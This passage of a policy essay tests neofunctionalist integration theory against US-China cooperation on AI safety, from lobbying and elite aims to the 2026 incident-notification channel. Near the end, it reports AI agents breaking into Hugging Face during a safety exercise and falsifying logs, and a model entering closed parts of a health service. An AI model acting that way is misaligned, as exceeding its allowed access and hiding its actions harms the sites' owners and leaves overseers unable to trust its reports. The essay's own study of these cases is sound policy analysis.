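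China's largest technology companies have access to the leadership but little independence from it. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the co-founder of Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later, the authorities halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled. They cited regulatory changes, but many observers saw the halt as punishment. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that Liang Wenfeng, the chief executive of the AI company DeepSeek, was invited to meet Premier Li Qiang and Xi soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. An executive in Liang's position may well persuade leaders in private. But if they refuse, the executive cannot safely rally public opinion against them, and neofunctionalism relies on such pressure to move a reluctant government.

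### The China AI Safety and Development Association

China's most visible AI safety organisation is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of an international AI summit in Paris. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* quotes CnAISDA as saying that it represents China in dialogue with AI security institutions abroad. As of mid-2025, it did not appear to test models itself, unlike the British and American institutes with similar names.

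Singer and colleagues trace the association to a small group of Chinese scientists who began worrying about AI safety in the late 2010s. Prominent Chinese figures then took part in the 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and signed a statement on extinction risk published by an American charity, the Center for AI Safety. Singer and colleagues believe this helped make AI safety a respectable policy concern in China. The episode is good evidence that ideas and prestige can cross the border even where organisations cannot.

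CnAISDA is still very different from the interest groups Haas described. The Geopolitechs newsletter article *notes from the paris ai action summit* calls it a loose network without a secretariat or executive body. It brings together universities, government-backed laboratories and the industry ministry's research bodies. One of these bodies, the China Center for Information Industry Development, also coordinates the China Semiconductor Industry Association and provides services to the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that the center may be there to represent industrial development and balance the safety advocates.

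The experts in this network can advise the government, and some are well connected. Fu Ying is a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet. But they have no independent membership to appeal to if the government ignores them. Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a part in international discussions, which gives the experts a platform for as long as the government finds their work abroad useful.

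Seventeen Chinese AI companies have also publicly endorsed a set of safety commitments, according to Concordia AI (2025), a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. These commitments concern the companies' own conduct. They may make joint technical standards easier to agree on, but they put no pressure on Beijing to accept limits.

### Could Nvidia's lobbying lead to spillover?

Nvidia designs the chips on which much of the world's AI runs and has a large commercial interest in both countries. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, called American controls on chip sales to China a failure. Shine's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'*, an article on a Shanghai news site, gives his reasons. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI chips had fallen from nearly 95 per cent to 50 per cent in about four years, and it had written off billions of dollars. He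 expected that market to be worth $50 billion in 2026. These figures come from an interested party, but they show how much Nvidia had at stake. The article also reports that Nvidia and other chipmakers had lobbied against the controls.

In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the US government had assured it of licences to resume selling the H20, a chip designed for China (Liberal.gr, *Ο CEO της Nvidia πούλησε μετοχές άνω των $50 εκατ*, based on CNBC's coverage). It is unclear how much the lobbying contributed, since the United States and China were also negotiating over trade that summer.

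Nvidia's request did not depend on a joint institution, although it resembles the business pressure that Haas saw in coal and steel. Nvidia was asking Washington to lift a restriction, and it has what it wants if the US government grants a licence and Beijing lets Chinese companies buy. Coal and steel firms sold within a scheme of common rules, so they had a reason to want the High Authority to enforce those rules.

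Nvidia's interests also conflict with restraint. A limit on training large models would probably reduce demand for its chips, and Engadget's *Jensen Huang is out as NVIDIA CEO* notes that Huang opposed more regulation of the industry. Lobbying for more chip sales could increase trade and bring the two economies closer together, which might help in other ways, but it could also make restraint less likely by giving Chinese developers more computing power.

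Nvidia's lobbying could produce spillover only if its sales came to depend on a joint scheme. If the two governments allowed exports on condition that a joint inspectorate could check where the chips were and how customers used them, Nvidia would need the inspectorate to succeed. If Chinese customers then avoided inspection by buying from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, Nvidia would have a commercial reason to demand that the inspectorate cover Huawei's chips too, which would be spillover in Haas's sense.

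No such scheme exists, and Nvidia has resisted some of the technology that might support one. In August 2025, shortly after Chinese regulators questioned the company about alleged back doors in the H20, Nvidia publicly rejected proposals to build remote shut-off switches into its chips. That position made commercial sense, since Chinese customers would be unlikely to buy chips they thought Washington could turn off. A joint inspectorate would have to overcome the same suspicion.

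Suspicion of ties to China can also damage a lobbyist in Washington. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026. Engadget reports that he had admitted an affair with a former technology executive whom others accused of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Before he left, Nvidia's board said it had no reason to believe that national security or company secrets were compromised. According to ITPro's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns*, the House Committee on Foreign Affairs had called for a closed briefing from him on 5 November, citing concern about China's access to sensitive American technology. The accusation is unproven, but Nvidia has lost its best-known advocate of selling chips to China, and other executives may now be more cautious about arguing for such sales.

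### How far the condition holds

The United States meets the condition at home. Groups form without permission, oppose the government and one another in public, and can punish politicians who ignore them. But there is little demand for joint authority. Most groups ask Washington for something it can grant alone, such as a chip licence or a safety law. The employees' letter is an exception, but its signatories would need many more allies, including some of the companies they work for.

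China does not meet the condition, even by Haas's lower standard. Mertha's research suggests that the government often tries to placate discontented citizens, but it does not tolerate groups that organise discontent independently of the party. Bargaining among government agencies partly substitutes for such groups. It might widen a technical project that the leadership already supports, because an agency could present the change as part of its normal work. But it is unlikely to bring about restraint on AI, which would slow an industry that Chinese leaders want to accelerate.

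Groups that span both countries meet this condition least well. American and Chinese firms have no counterpart to the European Round Table. The American Chamber of Commerce in China operates under Chinese rules that provide for chambers organised by country, and it represents foreign business there rather than American and Chinese firms with common demands. Engineers came closer to organising across the border in 2019, when Chinese programmers protested against working from nine to nine, six days a week, by listing offending companies on GitHub, a code-sharing site owned by Microsoft. Several Chinese web browsers blocked the page, and Microsoft employees published a letter urging their company to keep it online. China's highest court declared such hours illegal in 2021, though it is hard to tell how much the protest contributed. The campaign had no office or formal membership, which made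 it difficult to suppress but also left nobody to negotiate on its behalf.

The difference between the two political systems is a further obstacle. Haas expected states with very different parties and interest groups to agree on little beyond trivial matters. He thought one-party states with a shared programme could integrate, so on his account the mismatch matters more than authoritarianism itself. American groups could push Washington to accept limits on AI, but no Chinese group could push Beijing equally hard, and American opponents of an agreement would quickly point this out. Pressure for restraint from within China would have to come mainly from officials and the experts they trust.

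## Leaders and experts with compatible aims

If pressure for restraint inside China has to come from officials and their advisers, it matters whether their aims are compatible with those of their American counterparts. Neofunctionalists called this compatibility elite value complementarity, and it can exist even when the two sides want different things.

The founders of the Coal and Steel Community had different aims. French leaders wanted secure supplies of German coal and a check on the industry that had armed Germany. Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, wanted to end the Allied controls on that industry and have his country treated as an equal. Both could get what they wanted from the same High Authority. If each had wanted only to make more steel than the other, they would have had identical aims and much less reason to share an institution.

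In the encyclopedia article by Haas and colleagues, Haas required only limited agreement among elites. They can disagree about ends and means, reach the same decision for different reasons, and cooperate out of "sheer expediency". But each must expect a reward from the joint institution, and their values must be close enough for them to work together in it.

For spillover to lead to restraint, American and Chinese elites would eventually have to agree that advanced AI is dangerous, that the danger requires joint action, and that a joint body should have some power. They could agree on the danger but not on the need for joint action, or act jointly without giving a joint body any power.

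### Open, closed and mixed elites

Haas thought that open elites were better suited to spillover than other kinds. An open elite recruits from large parts of society, organises itself along rational and bureaucratic lines, and avoids firm ideological commitments. Its members can serve on a joint body and commit their followers to its decisions without feeling that they have betrayed anyone. Haas doubted that totalitarian leaders, or the small cliques that ruled some traditional societies, could adapt in this way.

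But Haas called one-party states with a shared programme "equally equipped" to integrate. He expected groups that mixed different kinds of elite to stress sovereignty, non-intervention and equality instead, unless a sudden common danger changed their minds. One of his examples was the Arab League, whose revolutionary and traditional governments interfered in one another's affairs instead of making joint policy.

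Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic council, is a test of the claim about totalitarian elites. Haas thought an integrated communist realm was taking shape around it, with each country specialising in certain industries. But when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed a common planning body in 1962, Romania's communist leaders refused. They wanted to build heavy industry, and specialisation would have left them supplying food and raw materials. In 1964 they declared that economic planning was a sovereign right. Comecon continued to work through national delegates until its members dissolved it in 1991, after most of their communist governments had fallen.

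This counts against Haas, though the test is imperfect. The Soviet Union dwarfed its partners, and Haas himself listed Comecon elsewhere in the article among organisations that rarely worked harmoniously because their members were so unequal. It is also hard to treat the bloc as a voluntary union, since Soviet troops had crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956. Still, the Romanians shared an ideology with Moscow but expected to lose from the scheme, and that expectation explains their refusal better than the type of elite does.

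The United States and China are a mixed pair, but China's elite is only partly closed in Haas's sense. The Communist Party has about 100 million members, promotes many engineers, and values industrial growth and technical competence, all of which he considered favourable. But it also has a firm ideology and does not tolerate organised dissent. De Gaulle led a pluralist democracy when he boycotted the Community, so an open elite does not guarantee cooperation either. Haas's typology gives some reason to be pessimistic about the United States and China, but what their leaders hope to gain matters more.

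### Trump, Xi and the American lead

According to the Chinese foreign ministry, Xi told President Donald Trump at the White House on 24 September 2026 that AI "must be kept under human control" and that the two countries should not guard against each other. The ministry said Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate more. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) compares this account with Trump's own statements. Hours before the meeting, Trump had posted that "I want to leave it exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. That week he also told the United Nations that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI. The White House had published no account of the meeting by the next morning, so the Chinese account is the only source for the warmer remarks.

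Trump was blunter after the summit. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot," he said. He put the American lead at a year or more. Trump was talking about sharing technology, but his reasoning also applies to Haas's theory, because a leader who expects to win alone sees little reward in a joint institution.

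Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary and a leading figure in the talks, came closest to the attitude Haas had in mind. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a speech on 10 November in which he said that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, but also said that their interests would not always coincide. Haas thought that such practical cooperation between governments that do not claim to share aims could be enough to begin with.

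At their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi again asked for coordination to keep AI under human control. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that Trump told the regional summit there that the United States opposed any "globalist" AI regulation. But a day later Trump announced "joint guardrails". Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) also quotes him as saying that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not ones that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". Bessent said that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. In the same interview, he called Chinese models dangerous and said that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier.

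By late November, both leaders accepted that AI carries serious risks and that some of them call for joint action. Neither had endorsed a joint body with authority over his own country's AI development. Xi has promoted the World AI Cooperation Organisation, and in November 2025 he suggested that it could set governance rules, according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. China launched it in July 2026 with 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. But that month Xi called for a "consensus-based" framework of global governance. Consensus gives every government a veto, so Xi can support global governance without accepting a limit that China dislikes.

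Xi's speech appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements about AI risk by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI, an American organisation that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, chose statements that suggest China would cooperate. The collection is good evidence that Chinese leaders talk about losing control of AI, but weaker evidence of what they would give up to prevent it.

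The two sides' aims might still be compatible on a narrower issue. Xi wants looser American controls on chips, as Roytburg notes, and many American officials worry about Chinese models that anyone can download and misuse. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, cite an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models did. Each government therefore has something the other wants, as France and Germany did in 1950, but neither leader publicly offered a trade that autumn.

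Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead in AI makes him more willing to approve talks. But Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Trump can approve talks without putting the lead at risk, but agreeing to limit capabilities might threaten it.

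### What officials have put in writing

Officials on both sides have written about severe AI risks, but they mostly plan to deal with them at home. In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House promised to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, but it also treated AI as a race to win and proposed countering Chinese influence in the international bodies that set AI rules. In September 2025, Chinese officials published a revised *AI Safety Governance Framework* that lists loss of control as a risk. The chair's statement from the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference, which China hosts each year in Shanghai, calls for risk warnings, emergency response systems and AI that "always remains under human control".

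*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) is a more systematic comparison. It covers 44 American and Chinese documents, including some from companies, and rates how closely the two countries' positions agree on each risk and policy. It found considerable overlap on transparency and reliability, which shows that there is plenty to discuss. But because the comparison was meant to find subjects for dialogue, its detailed analysis leaves out the topics on which agreement was weak, so it cannot show how large the disagreements are.

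American developers also define and test for dangerous capabilities, while Chinese developers acknowledge such tests but had not systematically adopted them, according to the literature review in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The gap has probably narrowed. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) cites a Concordia AI count that found five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results alongside at least one model over the past year. It also reports that Chinese researchers were publishing about 60 per cent more frontier AI safety papers a month in April 2026 than in June 2025.

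American policy moved away from the language of safety over part of the same period. In June 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* treats this change as part of a wider turn from managing shared risks to competition. By May 2026, however, the administration was considering government review of new models before release, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. This followed Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos, a model whose abilities had raised security concerns. American officials may therefore be moving closer to China's view that governments should supervise AI, but for reasons of national security that could also make them more suspicious of China.

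Some American officials value talks mainly as a source of information. Former officials who spoke to Chow for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) said the dialogue would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This purpose is compatible with regular meetings, and Chinese officials may well share it. But two governments that use a dialogue to study each other will each want to learn more than they reveal, and neither will be eager to give it powers of inspection.

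### Five dialogues among scientists

Scientists have gone much further than their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior researchers from China, the West and elsewhere. Four researchers convened the first meeting: Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* describes the meetings up to 2025, and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) covers the most recent one.

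| Dialogue | Main concern | What signatories wanted states to do together |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Uncontrolled development of frontier AI | Coordinate research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Catastrophic and existential risks | Prohibit systems that can replicate or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their makers, or help build weapons of mass destruction |
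| Venice, September 2024 | Safety as a "global public good" | Prepare for emergencies and fund research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI systems that deceive people and escape control | Set verifiable red lines, with an international body for standards and verification |
| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse | Recognise a common threat and coordinate prevention |

The scientists agree that the risks exist and call for joint action. In Venice and Shanghai they also supported a joint body, but they were cautious about its powers. Under the Venice proposal, excerpted in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, developers would have to satisfy their own country's authorities that their models were safe. An international body could later set standards for verification, which states could enforce by restricting access to their markets. Most of the coercive power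 would therefore stay with governments, but the proposal still goes well beyond anything Trump or Xi has endorsed.

Several signatories work close to the people who make decisions. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, signed in Beijing, as did Li Hang of ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai. Wei Kai, who heads the AI institute at a research academy under China's industry ministry, also signed in Shanghai. But the dialogues attract people who already worry about extreme risks, so their agreement is weak evidence of what most researchers in either country think.

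### What surveys of researchers can show

Surveys reach a wider group, though few have enough respondents in China for a good comparison. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses collected in June and July 2024. Among those who gave a country of work, 25 per cent (roughly 940 people) worked in the United States and 8 per cent (roughly 300) in China. When asked what one thing most worried them about AI, about 11 per cent of researchers named malicious use, the most common answer, while 4 per cent named alignment or control and only 3 per cent named existential risk.

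These figures suggest that the IDAIS scientists have unusual priorities. But somebody who worries most about misuse may also worry about losing control, and the survey predates the incidents of 2026 in which AI agents broke into outside websites. O'Donovan and colleagues ran the survey only in English and do not compare the American and Chinese answers in their main results.

An earlier survey of 2,778 researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Those who had graduated in Asia gave a median answer of 10 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for those who had graduated in North America. But the Asian group also gave a higher median probability to an extremely good outcome, 15 per cent compared with 10. Because "Asia" covers many countries besides China, the result is little more than evidence that fear of extinction is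 not confined to the West.

Researchers may share a fear but disagree about how urgent it is, and those who expect the danger to arrive much later have less reason to accept burdensome limits now. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants who knew the Chinese research community said many people there doubted that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would happen. A professor from China added that Chinese companies mostly wanted to use AI to make money. Several European participants were similarly sceptical, so Silicon Valley may be the exception, though there were too few interviews to settle the matter.

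Chinese students, some of whom will become researchers and officials, seem open to cooperation with the United States on AI. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) questioned 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University. Eighty per cent thought that AI would do more good than harm. About 61 per cent said that AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated, while 26 per cent thought it would be safe regardless. These answers show support for joint action, but a student can want the two governments to cooperate without wanting a joint body to overrule either of them.

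Relations between the two research communities are also strained. In 2026 the China Association for Science and Technology and several other Chinese scientific bodies shunned NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, after it refused papers from some Chinese scholars because of US sanctions. According to CoinGeek's *Chinese groups push for neutral global AI governance*, 16 scientific societies then issued a joint call for open AI development that condemned "technological hegemony". Scientists who agree about the risks may still be on opposite sides of a dispute over who can take part in research.

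### Is a shared fear of losing control enough?

Fear of losing control of AI might be enough to give the two governments compatible aims, since neither would benefit from a system that nobody controls. The Communist Party might fear for its rule and American leaders for their country's security, but Haas did not require them to share a reason. Wong (2026), in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, argues that the two countries share a strong interest in preventing this outcome, and proposes joint risk assessment and more academic collaboration. Chinese experts can also raise this fear with their country's top leaders. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned at that summer's Shanghai conference that self-improving AI could escape control, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports.

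Fear can also support the opposite policy. Bessent's answer to dangerous models was for American laboratories to stay ahead, and a Chinese official could easily reason the same way. Suppose a leader thinks that losing control of AI would do harm *L*, that a joint limit would lower its probability by *r*, and that accepting the limit would cost *c* in lost advantage. The limit is worth accepting if

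*r* × *L* > *c*.

If losing control would be a hundred times as bad as giving up the advantage, the limit is worth accepting only if it lowers the probability of losing control by more than one percentage point. Shared fear means both leaders put *L* high, but a leader who expects the other side to cheat will put *r* close to zero. Trump said in November that "whoever wins SI wins", using the administration's new name for AI, "super intelligence". A leader who believes that will put *c* very high.

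The two sides also suspect each other's motives for raising the subject. The Korea Times reports a warning from a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster that safety talks could become another way to contain Chinese technology. The newspaper recommends that each government learn what the other fears and what it is doing about it, without attempting a package deal. This is sensible advice for starting a dialogue, but governments that exchange this information would still be far from sharing authority.

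Shared fear is probably not enough to produce restraint. It gives both governments a reason to talk, and perhaps to warn each other about accidents, but it does not settle which of them would have to slow down, or by how much. Xi has no reason to want a freeze at present levels, because it would preserve the American lead. Trump has ruled out letting China catch up, which a common ceiling would allow. France and Germany could both gain from the High Authority because it gave them different things, but nobody has yet designed a limit on AI that would do the same for the United States and China.

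The aims of American and Chinese elites are therefore compatible enough for the two sides to exchange warnings and compare safety tests, but not to share power over AI development. The scientists who come closest to wanting shared power have influence but no authority. Elite aims can change faster than the other conditions for spillover, however. Within eight weeks, Trump went from wanting to leave AI "exactly where it is" to announcing joint guardrails, while China would take far longer to permit independent interest groups. But such a shift can be reversed just as quickly, and a joint institution would need years of steady support to grow.

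## Joint institutions with powers of their own

Cultivated spillover needs joint officials who are independent enough to draft proposals and arrange deals of their own. In Western Europe that independence rested on a right to propose measures, decisions that bound the member states, staff who took no orders from any government, and a court whose jurisdiction no member could refuse. American and Chinese officials started talking about AI again in 2026 but have built very little like this.

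### What made the European bodies supranational

In his encyclopedia article with colleagues, Haas describes the usual international organisation as a meeting of national delegates who follow instructions from home and mostly decide by unanimity. Technical experts advise them, and a central secretariat with minimal powers helps with the work.

The treaty that the six governments signed in April 1951 gave the High Authority a very different position. It had nine members with six-year terms, who could neither seek nor accept instructions from a government. Governments chose eight of them, and those eight chose the ninth. The High Authority raised its own money through a levy on coal and steel production, so governments could not withhold contributions in protest at its decisions. Its formal decisions were binding in every respect. It could also issue recommendations, which bound states or firms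 to a goal but let them choose the means. A Council of ministers, which Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had insisted on, acted as a check on its power.

The EEC's Commission had weaker powers of enforcement but strong control over the agenda. For most laws, the Council could act only on a proposal from the Commission, and it could amend that proposal only by a unanimous vote. Suppose the Commission proposed a grain price of 100, which one government supported, while the other five preferred 90. Because the five could not adopt 90 on their own, they had to win over the sixth government, persuade the Commission to change its proposal, or go without a common price. The Commission could therefore often decide which options the ministers had, even though it had no vote in the Council.

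The European Court's jurisdiction was compulsory, so a government could not stop a case by refusing to take part. Haas adds that because the Court had complete jurisdiction over economic integration, nobody could fight an unpopular central decision in national courts. The Court also restrained the other joint bodies. In its first judgments, in December 1954, it sided with France and Italy against the High Authority, which had allowed steel firms to depart slightly from their published prices.

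Compulsory jurisdiction mattered more than the early neofunctionalists expected. In 1963 the Court heard a complaint from Van Gend en Loos, a Dutch transport firm, that customs officers had charged it more duty on a German chemical than the EEC treaty allowed. The Dutch and Belgian governments argued that the question was outside the Court's jurisdiction. The judges disagreed and ruled that private parties could rely on the treaty in national courts. Importers could then help enforce Community law by suing, which few governments had foreseen when they signed the treaty. Niemann and Schmitter write that Schmitter himself was late to emphasise the Court's contribution.

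### How officials enlarge their own task

Haas distinguished three ways negotiators can settle a dispute. Suppose one government wants to cut tariffs by 40 per cent and another by 10. Left to themselves, they will probably cut by 10. A mediator might get them to split the difference at 25. Under what Haas called "upgrading common interests", the mediator brings in a related matter. The reluctant government accepts the cut of 40 per cent, and in return the members set up a fund to retrain its workers. The mediator then runs the fund and so gains a new task.

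The Community's first big farm agreement followed this pattern. At the end of 1961, France refused to let the customs union enter its second stage without a common farm policy. West Germany's manufacturers wanted the customs union, but its farmers feared competition from French grain. Sicco Mansholt, the Dutch commissioner for agriculture, had drafted the farm proposals, and the Commission kept revising them through weeks of talks that ran past the deadline of 31 December. The ministers officially stopped the clock and reached agreement on 14 January 1962. The agreement gave France markets for its farmers, West Germany the next stage of the customs union, and the Commission a large part in running the markets for grain, pork, eggs and other products.

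This is the best-known kind of evidence for cultivated spillover, but it is open to doubt. Tariffs on cars can fall whether or not there is a common price for wheat. The two tasks depended on each other mainly because France threatened to block one unless the other went ahead, so Lindberg's strict definition of spillover fits the case poorly. The agreement does show that a broker with the right to draft proposals can gain new tasks when other parties disagree.

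Niemann and Schmitter give six conditions for the Commission to succeed at this. Its members have to agree with one another. It has to shape the agenda, for example by timing its proposals well and staying close to the government that chairs the Council. It needs good relations with governments and interest groups, and the skill to broker compromises. It also has to use existing pressures as arguments, such as by pointing out that one common policy is failing for lack of another. Finally, it has to know how far the governments will let it go, and it misjudged this before de Gaulle's boycott in 1965.

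The Commission's influence depends partly on circumstances it does not control. It has fewer potential allies where interest groups are weak, and it does best when a powerful member state supports it. It may also have most influence when events move fast and governments lack information. In 1989, as communist rule was collapsing in Poland and Hungary, the Commission sought and won the job of coordinating Western aid to them. It later became a broker between the European Union and the countries that wanted to join. In the trade negotiations before the Amsterdam Treaty, the Commission achieved very little because it was divided, asked for too much and had few allies.

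Moravcsik, the critic who called neofunctionalism unfalsifiable, doubts that such officials matter much. *A New Statecraft?* (1999) examines five major European treaty negotiations and concludes that governments usually had the ideas and information they needed without the Commission's help. The main exception was the 1980s agreement that launched the single market. This finding is a serious problem for the claim that officials drive major treaty bargains. It applies less to everyday lawmaking, where the Commission did not have to rely on persuasion because the treaties gave it formal control over proposals.

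AI changes quickly and governments struggle to keep up, so the staff of a joint body that tested new models might soon understand them better than the ministers they served. That would be an advantage, but they would have few independent allies in China, and neither government has shown any wish to hire such staff.

### Are institutions a condition or a product?

This part of the theory seems circular. If spillover needs a supranational institution, and is also supposed to produce such institutions, then neofunctionalists have assumed what they set out to explain.

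The usual reply to the charge of circularity is that six governments chose to create the High Authority by treaty in 1951, before any spillover had taken place. From then on, each new step depended on the institution and also changed it. This is no more circular than a firm needing capital to earn profits and then reinvesting them.

But the reply limits what the theory can explain, because if the first institution comes from a political decision, spillover cannot account for that decision. Niemann and Schmitter concede that neofunctionalism cannot provide a general theory of how integration begins. The theory describes what might happen after Washington and Beijing set up an independent body, but it provides no mechanism that would lead them to set one up.

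Judging by world trade law, an institution can also start weak and gain powers later. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947 had no proper organisation behind it, and a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling. When governments founded the World Trade Organization in 1995, they agreed that rulings would stand unless every member rejected them. So compulsory jurisdiction grew out of an ordinary intergovernmental agreement, though it took almost fifty years and a new treaty.

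American governments of both parties blocked the appointment of judges to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. China refused to take part when the Philippines brought an arbitration case over the South China Sea in 2013, arguing that the tribunal had no jurisdiction, and rejected the ruling in 2016. Both countries have formally accepted compulsory jurisdiction but resisted it when it became inconvenient, and they would probably be even more reluctant to accept it over AI.

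### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They issued no joint statement, and the Biden administration left office without a second round. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the Geneva talks were not thought to have covered decisions about nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use such weapons. The White House published the commitment and a Chinese summary echoed it, but the two leaders set up no body to develop it or check compliance.

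AI talks resumed under Trump. At the Beijing summit in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start talks between their governments on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit does not mention AI and presents two new bodies, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, as the cornerstone of the agreement.

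The first session took place in New York in September, during the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson as saying that follow-up work would stay within the trade consultation mechanism. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the two sides, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (*商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). Roytburg reports Bessent as saying that the American side had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

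Days later, at the Washington summit, Trump and Xi endorsed both the talks and the notification idea. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American text, which says the two countries "established" a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits but only "agreed to establish" a channel for incidents. The official Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), has the same two elements and likewise puts the next round in November.

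Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The following day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "no major military operation" should start without a person involved. This goes well beyond the 2024 commitment, which covered only nuclear weapons.

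The understanding is also much vaguer. It appears in no written statement from the talks, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes. In the Chinese account, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports alongside Bessent's, Xi called on both countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. That account names no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech article. The same article raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Requiring approval of each strike would slow an army down considerably, but requiring it only for the operation would change almost nothing. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep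 humans in charge of military AI* notes.

It is unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place. The Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported beforehand that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November. The governments may have counted the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange. The Korea Times had read the American text that way in September, and Bessent said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue.

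### Who would answer the phone

The incident channel is the most concrete result of these meetings. As of 17 November, neither government had publicly said who would staff it, which incidents they would report or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI, or a market crash.

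Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

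These definitions would give different results for past incidents. In 2026 nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their actions. Another OpenAI model entered closed parts of an Australian health statistics service, though OpenAI reported no sign that it had reached individual patients' records. Both cases would meet Triolo's test if the target had been a Chinese service. The Australian case would probably fail Chan's test, because nobody seems to have been seriously harmed.

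Even with an agreed definition, a warning has to go through several steps. Suppose an American company's agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's network during a test. The company must notice and tell the US government. Triolo says both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report such incidents. American officials must then decide that the break-in is serious enough to mention, reach the right person in Beijing, and convince that person it was an accident. The officials could decide at any of these points to say nothing, and there would be no joint official to object.

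Triolo also thinks the channel would need some dedicated technical staff, perhaps from existing AI safety institutions. Specialists from both governments who dealt with each other every week might develop common habits, as Lindberg expected of civil servants in Brussels. But they would still work for their own governments, so an American specialist would need Washington's permission to show China the full logs of an incident.

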